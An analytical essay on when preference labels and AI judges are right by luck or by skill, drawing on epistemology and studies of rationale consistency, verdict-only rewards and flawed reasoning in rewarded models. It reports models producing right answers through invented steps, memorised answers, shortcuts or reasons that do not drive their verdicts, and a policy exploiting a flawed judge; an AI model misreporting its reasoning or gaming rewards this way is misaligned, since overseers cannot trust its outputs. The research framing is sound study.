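A tired rater has the skill but is in poor shape. Suppose she is right on 95% of items in her first hour and 75% in her fifth. If she guesses whenever she can't work out the answer, the lucky share of her right labels rises from about 5% to a third. She would still do well on a test the next morning. She needs shorter shifts rather than more training, and the developer can find this out only by spreading gold questions through the whole session.

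A skilled and alert doctor may have to judge a recommended dose without seeing the patient's weight or kidney function. If she approves the usual adult dose and it happens to suit this patient, her label is right by luck. The fault is in her situation, so the developer should give her the patient's record. The AI judges in Ghafouri's hospital test were in a similar situation when they saw only an agent's final answer.

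It isn't always obvious which situations count as suitable. Rater C has a stable disposition to be right whenever the longer response is better, so C might seem competent in batches of that kind. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* describes Sosa's view that the suitable situations are partly those in which a society values good performance. For example, people care how well someone sees when sober, alert and in good light. Developers want labels that are right whichever response is longer, so C's disposition isn't the competence they need.

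Sosa's account also allows apt successes that could easily have been failures. Pritchard (2009), in *Apt performance and epistemic value*, imagines an archer who picks a target at random and hits it, unaware that force fields protect all the others. Her shot is apt but not safe. Pritchard says the same of Henry's belief about the one real barn in a county of façades, and concludes that apt belief isn't always knowledge. Sosa accepts that such beliefs are unsafe but still counts them as knowledge. Aptness helps an auditor explain why a past label was right, but to predict whether the next one will be right, the auditor also needs to check for similar-looking items that the rater would mislabel.

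Sometimes a rater's label is right partly because of someone else's skill. Pritchard adapts a case from Jennifer Lackey in which a traveller asks the first adult she meets for directions and gets accurate ones. She now knows the way, but most of the credit belongs to the person she asked. Sosa answers that the competence can be social, with only part of it in the traveller. A rater who looks up drug doses in a good reference book is in the same position. Her audit score measures her accuracy with the book, so the developer should test her again before taking it away.

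Sosa also contrasts a quiz-show contestant, who guesses because any right answer wins, with an oncologist, who aims to be right through expertise and should otherwise withhold judgment. A labelling task that forces a choice on every item puts raters in the contestant's position. An option to skip would let a good rater withhold judgment when an oncologist would.

### A reliable judge that nobody understands

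Laurence BonJour describes a perfectly reliable clairvoyant, Norman, who has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks this belief isn't justified, even though a reliable process produced it.

An AI judge could resemble Norman if it were right on 97% of items across many subjects and nobody could explain how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies to BonJour, and they have different implications for this judge.

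Goldman suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they trust and distrust, and that clairvoyance resembles the ones they distrust. That would explain why we are reluctant to credit Norman, but it wouldn't show that anything is wrong with his belief. People might distrust an AI judge for the same reason and change their minds after seeing its record.

Jack Lyons instead requires that a process like Norman's develop through a combination of learning and innate constraints, not from something like an encounter with radioactive waste. An AI judge's abilities come from training a fixed design, which is roughly similar, although Lyons was writing about minds.

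Goldman also suggested that reasons for doubt may cancel Norman's justification. This reply counts most against AI judges, because developers know that they have favoured longer answers and answers in certain positions.

The developer can test the AI judge, whereas Norman has never checked his power. If Norman had written down a thousand beliefs it gave him and found them all true, he would have good reason to trust the next one. So BonJour's case is no reason to reject a well-tested AI judge just because nobody understands how it works. The judge's correct labels can have warrant if it is also reliable in the cases where the developer will use it. But without an explanation of how it works, the developer has to test it more widely to find out where it fails.

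It must also be possible for the judge to fail the tests. In an example from Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne reads her fuel gauge, believes the tank is as full as the gauge indicates, and notes that gauge and tank agree. After many readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, but no reading could have led her to any other conclusion. A developer makes the same mistake by scoring an AI judge against an answer key written by the same model. A key written by other models is only partly independent if those models share the judge's errors, and Kohli's nine judges often made the same errors as one another.

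### Reliabilism about algorithms

*Grounds for trust* (2019) developed *computational reliabilism*, which applies reliabilism to computer simulations, and Durán extends it to machine learning. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, even if nobody can follow the algorithm's steps. Evidence of reliability includes technical performance, fit with expert knowledge and established science, and the results of debate and replication by other researchers.

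Durán discusses a classifier that two computer scientists trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted by the police from everyone else. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well it separated the two groups. When the researchers retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was sound. Durán replies that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, so facial features alone can't justify calling someone a criminal. The random-label test doesn't answer this, because accuracy would also fall if the original classifier had succeeded by luck, by learning some irrelevant difference between the two sets of photographs.

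Durán adds that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best diagnoses. That gap was a good reason to test the system again before using it in those countries, although matching local doctors isn't the same as being right.

The main weakness of computational reliabilism as a guide to auditing is that Durán doesn't say how to weigh the different kinds of evidence. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) gives a more definite procedure for language models when no trusted answer is available, using four tiers of behavioural tests for each recommendation. A recommendation that fails either of the first two tiers gets a grade of no warrant. One that fails at the third gets conditional warrant, one that fails only at the fourth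 gets basic warrant, and one that passes all four gets strong warrant. The researchers acknowledge they can't directly check whether these grades match real warrant, because nobody can observe it.

Other philosophers doubt that reliability is enough. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people implicitly adopt reliabilism about machine learning, but that it falls short where using a model requires moral justification. This may well apply to a judge that decides which medical advice a chatbot learns to give. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that opaque AI doesn't fit the usual account of how scientists trust one another.

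### Whether warrant adds anything to a right label

Plato noticed that a true belief about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there just as well as knowledge does. Linda Zagzebski similarly argues that a good espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Philosophers call this the *swamping problem*, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. It applies to labels too, since a label that is right by luck and one that is right through skill can be identical in the training data.

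The objection assumes that the label is right, but a lab usually knows this only for gold questions. For other labels, the rater's reliability is one of the lab's main reasons for thinking they are right.

Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, argue that how a label was produced matters even when the label is known to be right, because a reliable process makes further true beliefs more likely. They imagine a driver who has to choose the correct road at two forks and whose navigation system gives the right direction at the first. If the system is reliable, it will probably be right at the second fork too, but the driver has no such assurance if it was right by chance.

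Suppose that half of a laboratory's raters are right 95% of the time and the other half guess between two options. After seeing one right label from an unknown rater, the laboratory should estimate a 79% chance that the rater will get the next item right. That estimate should rise to 95% if the laboratory learns that the label came from a skilled rater, and fall to 50% if it learns that the label was a guess.

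Goldman and Olsson's reply depends on four conditions, and a laboratory meets some better than others. First, similar problems must recur, and they do because the laboratory needs thousands of labels. Second, the same method must remain available, but raters leave and companies retire AI models. Third, people must tend to reuse a method that has caused no visible trouble. Laboratories do this, but they will also reuse rater C if the audit doesn't reveal C's errors. Fourth, a method that is reliable now must stay reliable in similar cases. This condition is the least secure because the laboratory may move a rater from prose to code or ask her to judge a new model.

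Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, objects that the future value belongs to the coffee machine, not the cup. Applied to labelling, the objection is that the extra value belongs to the rater, not the label. Olsson (2009), in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, had already told an earlier critic, Markus Werning, that the extra value of knowledge is *indicator value*, like the value of a medical test result that is good news because it indicates health.

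Pritchard's objection matters to a laboratory that buys a finished dataset and will never use the raters again. If the laboratory already knew that a label was right, it would gain nothing from learning that the rater was skilled. Goldman and Olsson's reply works well for a laboratory deciding whom to employ next month, because a skilled rater is likely to keep producing correct labels.

Their reply also matters for honest errors, because a reliable process can produce a wrong label. Olsson answers that a true belief has value of its own which a false one lacks, and that an error may make people less willing to use the method again. That unwillingness can be a mistake. Suppose a rater who is right 95% of the time misses a gold question, while someone who guesses gets it right. A laboratory that judged them by this one question would keep the guesser, even though the first rater still has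 a 95% chance of being right on the next item and the guesser has a 50% chance.

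## Checking the reasons behind a right answer

Suppose two raters both mark the "yes" response as better in the boiling-water pair. The first explains that air pressure falls with altitude, and the second that the response gives an exact figure. Their labels get the same score in an accuracy audit, but their reasons suggest that only the first rater was judging the physics. Several research teams now score AI judges on their reasons as well as their verdicts.

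### Comparing a judge's reasons with experts' reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of human experts' reasons also appear among an AI judge's reasons. They used NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, in which people explained their preferences in writing, and took 250 pairs of responses from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and engineering, and multilingual tasks.

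GPT-5 split the comments on each pair into separate points. It kept specific criticisms, merged duplicates, and dropped vague remarks and points where the experts contradicted one another. The team kept pairs with three to seven points (4.37 on average) and checked 93 examples by hand.

An AI judge then lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in order of importance and gives its verdict. A second language model matches the two lists. A match scores 1 if the judge has identified the same problem with the same evidence, and 0 if the judge missed the problem, contradicted the experts or was too vague to locate it. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one expert point, so one sweeping remark can't earn credit several times. The average over all pairs is the judge's *rationale consistency*:

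rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (Sₖ / Hₖ)

Here N is the number of pairs, Hₖ is the number of expert points on pair k, and Sₖ is the highest total match score available under the one-to-one rule. A judge that fully matches one of four points and half-matches another scores 1.5/4, or 0.375, on that pair.

In one pair, a user had asked for advertisements for "Tips", built on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Response A offered slogans with hashtags. Response B offered three labelled options under a heading that promised fewer than 100 characters each. The experts preferred B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3:

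| Experts' point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never mentions the name "Tips" | Missed | Matched |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Missed | Matched |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Matched |

The reasons o3-mini gave were that B's heading mentioned the limit, B used emoji and B labelled its options. It gave the right verdict but none of the four expert points, while o3 gave three of them.

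The difference suggests how each model might fail. If B had kept its heading but been 150 characters long, o3-mini's first reason would still have applied, but o3's point about length would not. An auditor could write that version of B to test whether the length of the advertisements affected o3-mini's verdict.

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy and rationale consistency usually rose together across 19 models, with large exceptions. For example, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

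The team calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term normally refers to a model that behaves well in training to protect other aims. Nothing in the advertising example suggests that o3-mini had such aims. Its verdict seems more likely to have come from a lucky cue. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the clearer term "spurious correctness".

### What happens when only verdicts earn rewards

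Wang and colleagues also trained AI judges to serve as reward models. They rewarded one version for each right verdict. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for the judge's reasons, so a right verdict without any matching reasons earned no reward.

The score for reasons was average precision, which gives more credit to matches near the top of the judge's list:

average precision = (1/H) × Σ (share of the first k reasons that match), summed over each position k that holds a match

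Suppose the experts made four points and the judge matched two of them. If the matches are first and third on its list, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If they are third and fourth, it is (1/3 + 2/4)/4, or 0.21.

Before training, the judge's rationale consistency was 0.25 on HelpSteer3 and 0.24 on a separate set of creative writing. The table compares the two kinds of training, using the larger of the team's two models for the accuracy figures:

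| Measure | Rewards for verdicts only | Rewards for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Policy's score on Arena Hard, hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Policy's score on Arena Hard, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |

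RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content when style favors the worse response. The last two rows show results for policies that the team trained with each judge as the reward model. The gain on creative writing is well outside the margin of error, but the intervals for hard prompts overlap.

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. Rewarding reasons helped greatly on HelpSteer3, which also supplied the training data, but on creative writing, consistency ended only slightly above its level before training. The judge may have learned both how to judge and what HelpSteer3's experts tend to mention.

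The verdict-only judge also became less specific. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With rewards for reasons, this share fell to 0.05%. The scoring probably explains part of that fall. GPT-5 had been told to keep only criticisms in the experts' lists, so praise could not earn a reward.

Rewarding reasons alone failed because the judge learned to list the right reasons and then gave verdicts that didn't follow from them. This shows that a judge can write good reasons without basing its verdict on them.

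Two other teams have found similar effects. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to list the differences between two responses before choosing one. When they rewarded only its verdicts, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%, but the share of reference reasons that the judge found fell from 68.3% to 54.1%. The rate of right verdicts without those reasons rose from 10.8% to 22.5%. When they rewarded reasons too, accuracy reached 77.7% and that rate fell to 4.6%.

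Lai and colleagues found more mixed results. On HelpSteer3, verdict-only training raised the share of right verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9% in a model with 14 billion parameters. In a model with 8 billion, the share fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%. Verdict-only training therefore doesn't always make reasons worse, but it didn't make them much better in either model.

Lai and colleagues also tested whether a judge's reasons affect the policy trained with it. Two judges had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.7% and 74.1%, but 59% of the first judge's right verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of the second's. The policy trained with the first judge kept earning higher rewards while its performance on other tests collapsed. The policy trained with the second improved. Across the judges in the study, the share of verdicts that were right for sound reasons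 correlated at 0.947 with the policy's later performance, compared with 0.366 for accuracy alone. The study covered only a handful of judges, so these correlations could easily change with more.

These three studies are not fully independent. All of them trained Qwen3 models, used HelpSteer3, and relied on language models to prepare the reference reasons.

### What the matching can miss

Low rationale consistency doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad. Experts write down only some of their reasons, and a judge gets no credit for a valid reason the experts left out. If the experts' list contains only criticisms, the judge also gets no credit for a valid reason in favour of a response, such as its clear explanation.

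The experts' pooled lists may also be longer than any one expert's comments. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user claims that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised a minister. Three experts preferred the response that gave the facts about the minister, Geoffrey Howe. Their pooled list makes three points about the other response: it claimed without support that Howe felt "mesmerized", failed to reject the user's premise, and digressed into a discussion of metaphor. The third expert's quoted comment makes only the first point, so it would score 0.33 on its own. The best AI judges' score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how a typical expert would score against colleagues.

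Credit can also go to observations that don't support the verdict. The fourth point in the advertising example is a fault in B, the response that the experts preferred. By noticing it, o3 showed that it had read both responses carefully, but the fault can't be why B won.

The matching depends on a language model. Wang and colleagues replaced theirs with a stronger one and got nearly identical scores (R² = 0.983, where 1 means one set of scores perfectly predicts the other). That rules out a quirk of one matcher, but two models can make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* gives some reason for caution. In that 2026 study, language models mostly reached only fair agreement with a legal expert on whether passages from court cases gave enough support for the outcome. However, the sample had just 30 documents, and the task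 was harder than matching two short lists.

Lai and colleagues relied on a single model even more heavily. Gemini 3 Pro wrote their reference reasons and checked the judges' reasons against them. When they tested it as a judge, it had the lowest rate of unsound reasons, 5.6% on HelpSteer3. It may have been the best judge, but its reasons were also the most likely to resemble the reference reasons, because it had written those too. The team checked Gemini's matching against human annotators, which addresses matching errors but not this advantage.

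They acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can support the same verdict, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models' reasons tend to match the reference reasons. That match is weaker evidence than it looks. It could occur because only one good reason exists, or because training has taught the models to mention the same things.

Reference reasons can be rationalisations too. For two of their three benchmarks, Lai and colleagues gave Gemini the right label and asked it to explain that label. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) reports that researchers usually collect human reasons the same way, by showing people the correct label first. Its annotators chose the label themselves and marked the words that supported it, because people often make mistakes when they explain someone else's choice.

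### Having a reason and judging because of it

Even if a rater's stated reasons matched the experts' perfectly, they might not be the reasons behind the rater's choice. If someone had asked Ingrid why she thought the neighbourhood was dangerous, she might have cited the evidence she had ignored rather than the black cat. Similarly, a rater could pick a response because it is longer, then look for an error in the shorter one and give that as the reason.

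AI judges often write their reasons before their verdict, but this order doesn't show that the verdict depends on the reasons. A model may already favour one response when it starts writing, and then produce reasons to fit. To find out, researchers have to change something, such as the reasons, and see whether the verdict changes.

One way to check a judge's reasons is to change a cue that isn't evidence. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls a judge *cue-invariant* if such a change alters neither its verdict nor its explanation. In a constructed example, an auditor tells the judge that a famous company wrote the "no" response about boiling water, without changing either response. If the judge switches to "no" and explains that this response is more accurate, its explanation leaves out what caused the switch.

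Another method changes the verdict or the reasons directly. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) did this with a fact-checking model that can fill in missing words anywhere in a text. The researchers first locked in a wrong verdict and let the model write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the correct answer. In the reverse test, they supplied the justification, and the model's verdict depended strongly on the quality of that justification. Yet when the model worked normally, it settled on a verdict within the first few steps, before it had written most of its reasons. A model can therefore reach a verdict early and still be open to changing it because of what it writes next.

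An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret than a changed one. Suppose a rater knows why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain and also likes long answers. If an auditor could remove her knowledge, she would still choose the same answer because it is longer. That wouldn't show that her knowledge played no part in the original label, since either reason alone was enough. To learn more, the auditor would have to remove both reasons or put them in conflict.

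### Whether asking raters for reasons improves their labels

Wang and colleagues state that asking raters for reasons makes them more careful and their labels more reliable. They cite earlier work on preference data for this claim and didn't test it themselves.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of responses and which reason they chose for their preference, such as "more helpful" or "more accurate". Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other. Agreement was not clearly higher among those who chose the same reason (p = 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Every label came with a reason, so the study can't show whether giving reasons changed the labels.

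*Closing the Loop* (2023) compared how people labelled social media posts as sponsored or not, with and without explanations written by ChatGPT. The explanations raised absolute agreement by 17%. But the labellers read reasons rather than giving their own, and they may have agreed more because they all followed the same explanation, whether or not it was right.

This evidence gives little support to the idea that writing reasons makes raters more accurate. A direct test would be to ask a randomly chosen half of the raters for reasons and compare the two halves' accuracy on gold questions. Asking for reasons could raise or lower accuracy, since a rater who has to defend each choice may check more carefully or may favour whichever response is easier to defend.

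### Right answers from flawed solutions

The same problem arises when a model's rewards come from an automatic check of its final answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding right answers still teaches sound reasoning. Their argument concerns a common training method that samples a group of solutions to each question and scores each solution by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Training then makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely.

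Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound solution reaches the right answer, β the same chance for a flawed one, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average scores are:

sound solutions: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed solutions: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, sound solutions score above zero on average and flawed ones score below zero. Training should then increase the share of sound solutions, even though nobody checks the reasoning.

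The result concerns averages, so it doesn't protect against every kind of flawed solution. In a constructed example, a model uses three methods, and α is 90% and β is 20%:

| Method | Share of solutions | Chance of a right answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 30% | 90% | +1.00 |
| Careless reasoning | 60% | 10% | −0.63 |
| Remembering the answer and inventing the steps | 10% | 80% | +0.79 |

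Flawed solutions average −0.43, as the formula predicts, but one flawed method, remembering the answer, scores +0.79, so training reinforces it almost as strongly as sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed reasoning when their assumption fails, but in this example it does so even though the assumption holds.

Their experiments address a puzzle about such training. Researchers often measure *Pass@K*, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Trained models do better than untrained ones on one attempt, but the untrained ones often catch up when K is large. Some researchers concluded that training teaches no new reasoning and only makes existing solutions more frequent.

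Wen and colleagues reply that Pass@K gives too much credit to luck. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. The team therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and called this measure *CoT-Pass@K* (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning). A small language model checked each solution several times.

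On AIME questions from 2024 and 2025, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one on this measure at every K up to 1,024. It had little or no advantage on three other sets of questions. The team attributes this to easy or familiar problems in two of the sets and to a large share of physics questions in the third.

The team also repeated the training and found that the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps, though slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those right answers still had flawed reasoning.

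### How flawed solutions reach the right answer

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined such solutions from a small model that had earned rewards for right answers. Four annotators found six kinds of flaw:

| Flaw | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero |
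| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 |
| Generalising from a few cases | 21 | Testing 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for all numbers |
| "Miracle step" | 21 | Writing the correct answer after steps that don't lead to it |
| Unproved assumption | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the largest area |
| Harmless error | 15 | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value |

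Some flawed solutions that reach the right answer involve more luck than others. A solver who forgets to check that x isn't zero may have done everything else properly, while one who crosses out sixes to simplify a fraction would get nearly every other fraction wrong. The rate of "flawed" solutions in any study therefore depends on how strict the checker is.

To investigate miracle steps, the team made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right one for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other flaws. By chance, 64 different guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one only about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many answers, but note that their evidence is only correlational.

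They then trained a second model with rewards for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a reward model used it to score solutions from 0 to 10. On AIME 2024, the second model had a 62.6% chance of producing at least one correct and properly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7% for the model rewarded only for answers. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because longer solutions offered more chances for mistakes.

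Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged which solutions were properly reasoned, so the second model may have learned to satisfy Gemini in particular. Human checkers found no sign that Gemini favoured the second model. The team could not separate the effects of the marking schemes from those of learning from a stronger model.

These results are consistent with those of Wen and colleagues, who compared a model trained on answers with an untrained one. Mang and colleagues compared a model trained on answers with one trained on reasoning. Rewarding right answers can work better than no training and still work much worse than rewarding good solutions.

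### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Correct reasoning can also be decoration. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting a model's reasoning short at each point and making it answer at once. They compared the probability of its final answer after each cut with the probability after the full reasoning:

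causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the length of the reasoning, pₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first k words or word fragments, and JS is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If a model gives its final answer a probability of 90% before writing anything and that probability never changes, the score is zero. If the probability climbs from 10% to 90% as the model writes, the score is well above zero.

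The team also measured *sufficiency*. A second model predicted the answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without it, and the reasoning passed if the two answers matched. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass without including every step.

They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only right answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On puzzles where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well, which suggests the reasoning contributed very little.

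This result partly conflicts with the claim that rewards for right answers encourage correct reasoning, because reasoning has to be fairly complete to be correct. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the conflict. Wen and colleagues used competition mathematics, where a model with 32 billion parameters can rarely produce the answer at once. The small model in the puzzle study found ways to rearrange a grid of numbers without working through the steps, and its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

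The two studies also address different questions. A model's answer may depend heavily on reasoning that contains a mistake, and a model that can already produce the right answer may write a flawless proof that the answer doesn't depend on. Yu and colleagues found two remedies for unused reasoning. Training on as few as 64 worked examples before training with rewards began raised causal importance from about 0.05 to about 0.4 on eight difficult puzzles. Adding a reward for causal importance or sufficiency improved both measures without lowering accuracy, but neither remedy guarantees that the reasoning is correct.

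### Shortcuts on difficult science questions

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The solutions came from eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which developers have since replaced. The study tested finished models, so it can't show whether rewarding right answers caused the shortcuts.

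The team counted a solution as a shortcut if it replaced the step that the problem was meant to test with guessing, searching or an unproved formula. Among right answers, the share that used shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the share was 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions.

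A shortcut in this sense isn't always luck. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so the matching product proved that the answer was right, and the model had good grounds for giving it.

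A panel of three AI judges identified the shortcuts. Ren and colleagues compared the panel with experts on 300 solutions, chosen to include many suspected shortcuts. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The researchers conclude that their figures are lower bounds, but at those error rates the panel would report too many shortcuts whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions contained one. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so its false-alarm rate must vary with the material, and it is unclear whether the figure for any one model is too high or too low.

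The ranking may also favor models that served as judges. No judge assessed its own solutions, so a shortcut in a judge's solution was flagged only if both other judges agreed. Other models' solutions needed only two votes out of three. Gemini 3.1 Pro was on the panel, so the stricter rule may have helped it achieve the lowest rate of flagged shortcuts.

The team also told models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. With the strictest instructions, the shortcut rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and models declined 22.5% of questions. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of questions with right answers and no shortcut fell by only 3.4 points, from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy therefore came from shortcuts, though the instructions also prevented some right answers that the models could have reached without shortcuts.

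## What a reward model learns from lucky labels and from honest errors

Suppose a careful physicist labels a set of response pairs, and someone else labels the same pairs by tossing a coin and happens to match her every time. If one developer trains on the physicist's labels and another on the coin-tosser's, starting from the same model and using the same settings, they will end up with the same reward model, because training uses only the responses and the recorded choices.

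A lucky right label therefore does no harm by itself, as the swamping problem suggests. But developers collect many labels from each rater, and luck can do harm in three ways. First, the rater's other labels may be wrong, since someone tossing a coin would match the physicist on all ten pairs only about once in a thousand attempts. Second, raters may be ignorant about one kind of item, which leaves the model with no useful labels for that kind. Third, right labels can coincide with a cue such as length, whoever gave them. If the longer response is better in every pair, a thousand right labels fit a preference for length as well as a preference for quality.

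### One error rate, several patterns

The three hypothetical raters from the accuracy audit are each right 80% of the time. A makes random mistakes, B knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, and C picks the longer response. Suppose each rater labels a large set of pairs once, and every pair has a definite right answer.

If B's gaps in knowledge are scattered at random, B has a 60% chance of knowing the right label for each pair and a 20% chance of not knowing it but guessing correctly. B therefore has the same 80% chance as A of labeling each pair correctly. The two raters' labels then follow the same distribution, so reward models trained on them will be equally good on average, even though a quarter of B's right labels are lucky and none of A's are.

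The effect of such errors is easy to calculate. If careful judges would prefer a response with probability p, and a share ε of labels flip at random, the preference in the data becomes:

observed preference = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

If 20% of labels are flipped, a 90% preference becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a preference p into a difference between two scores, equal to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Here that difference falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The preference still favours the same response, as it does at any flip rate below 50%. The score difference shrinks most for strong preferences. It falls from 4.60 to 1.35 for a 99% preference, and from 0.41 to 0.24 for a 60% preference.

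The developer can make up for random flips by collecting more labels. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the share favoring one response ends up only 60% as far from one half as it would have been. When the preference is close to even, measuring it equally well therefore takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels.

A developer who knows the flip rate can also correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model:

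corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss on the labels before any flips. At a flip rate of 50%, the formula divides by zero because the labels then contain no information. The formula also assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, which is false for C and may be false for B.

Suppose B knows everything except science, and 40% of the pairs are about science. B's average error rate is still 20%, and so is C's, but the errors now fall on particular kinds of pair. The table shows what a reward model would learn if it had plenty of labels and could fit them exactly:

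| Labels from | Error rate | Score difference in favour of the better response |
|---|---|---|
| A, or B with scattered gaps | 20% on every pair | 1.39 on every pair |
| B, ignorant only of science | 50% on science, 0% elsewhere | Zero on science, large elsewhere |
| C | 100% where the better response is shorter, 0% elsewhere | Large, but in the wrong direction where the better response is shorter |

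The model learns nothing about science from B's labels. It may still apply what it learned from other subjects to science, which will help if good science answers resemble good answers in those subjects and hurt if they don't.

C's labels teach the reward model that longer is better, and collecting more of them doesn't help, because ten thousand would fit that rule as perfectly as one thousand. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe a similar mathematical result for DPO. Even with unlimited data, a model can keep relying on an irrelevant feature if that feature predicts which response wins or correlates with differences in quality. Both conditions depend on the pairs that developers collect, so more pairs from the same source don't fix the problem.

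Real datasets mix raters. If 60% of labels come from raters like A and 40% from raters like C, overall accuracy is still 80%. But where the better response is shorter, only 48% of labels are right, so the pooled labels slightly favour the worse response. If people who toss coins replace the raters like C, overall accuracy falls to 68%, but it is 68% on both kinds of pair, so most labels favour the better response whether it is longer or shorter. An accuracy audit would rank the first group of raters higher, although the second would produce the better reward model for a batch in which good answers are often short.

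### Deleting wrong labels and correcting them

Developers who find wrong labels often delete them. Suppose C has labelled 1,000 pairs and a perfect checker finds the 200 wrong labels, all of them on the pairs in which the better response is shorter. Deleting those pairs leaves 800 in which the longer response is always better, so nobody can tell from the remaining data whether C was rewarding length or quality.

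Correcting the 200 labels gives a different result:

| Dataset | Labels that are right | Labels that fit "longer is better" |
|---|---|---|
| C's original 1,000 labels | 80% | 100% |
| 800 left after deleting the wrong ones | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 after correcting the wrong ones | 100% | 80% |

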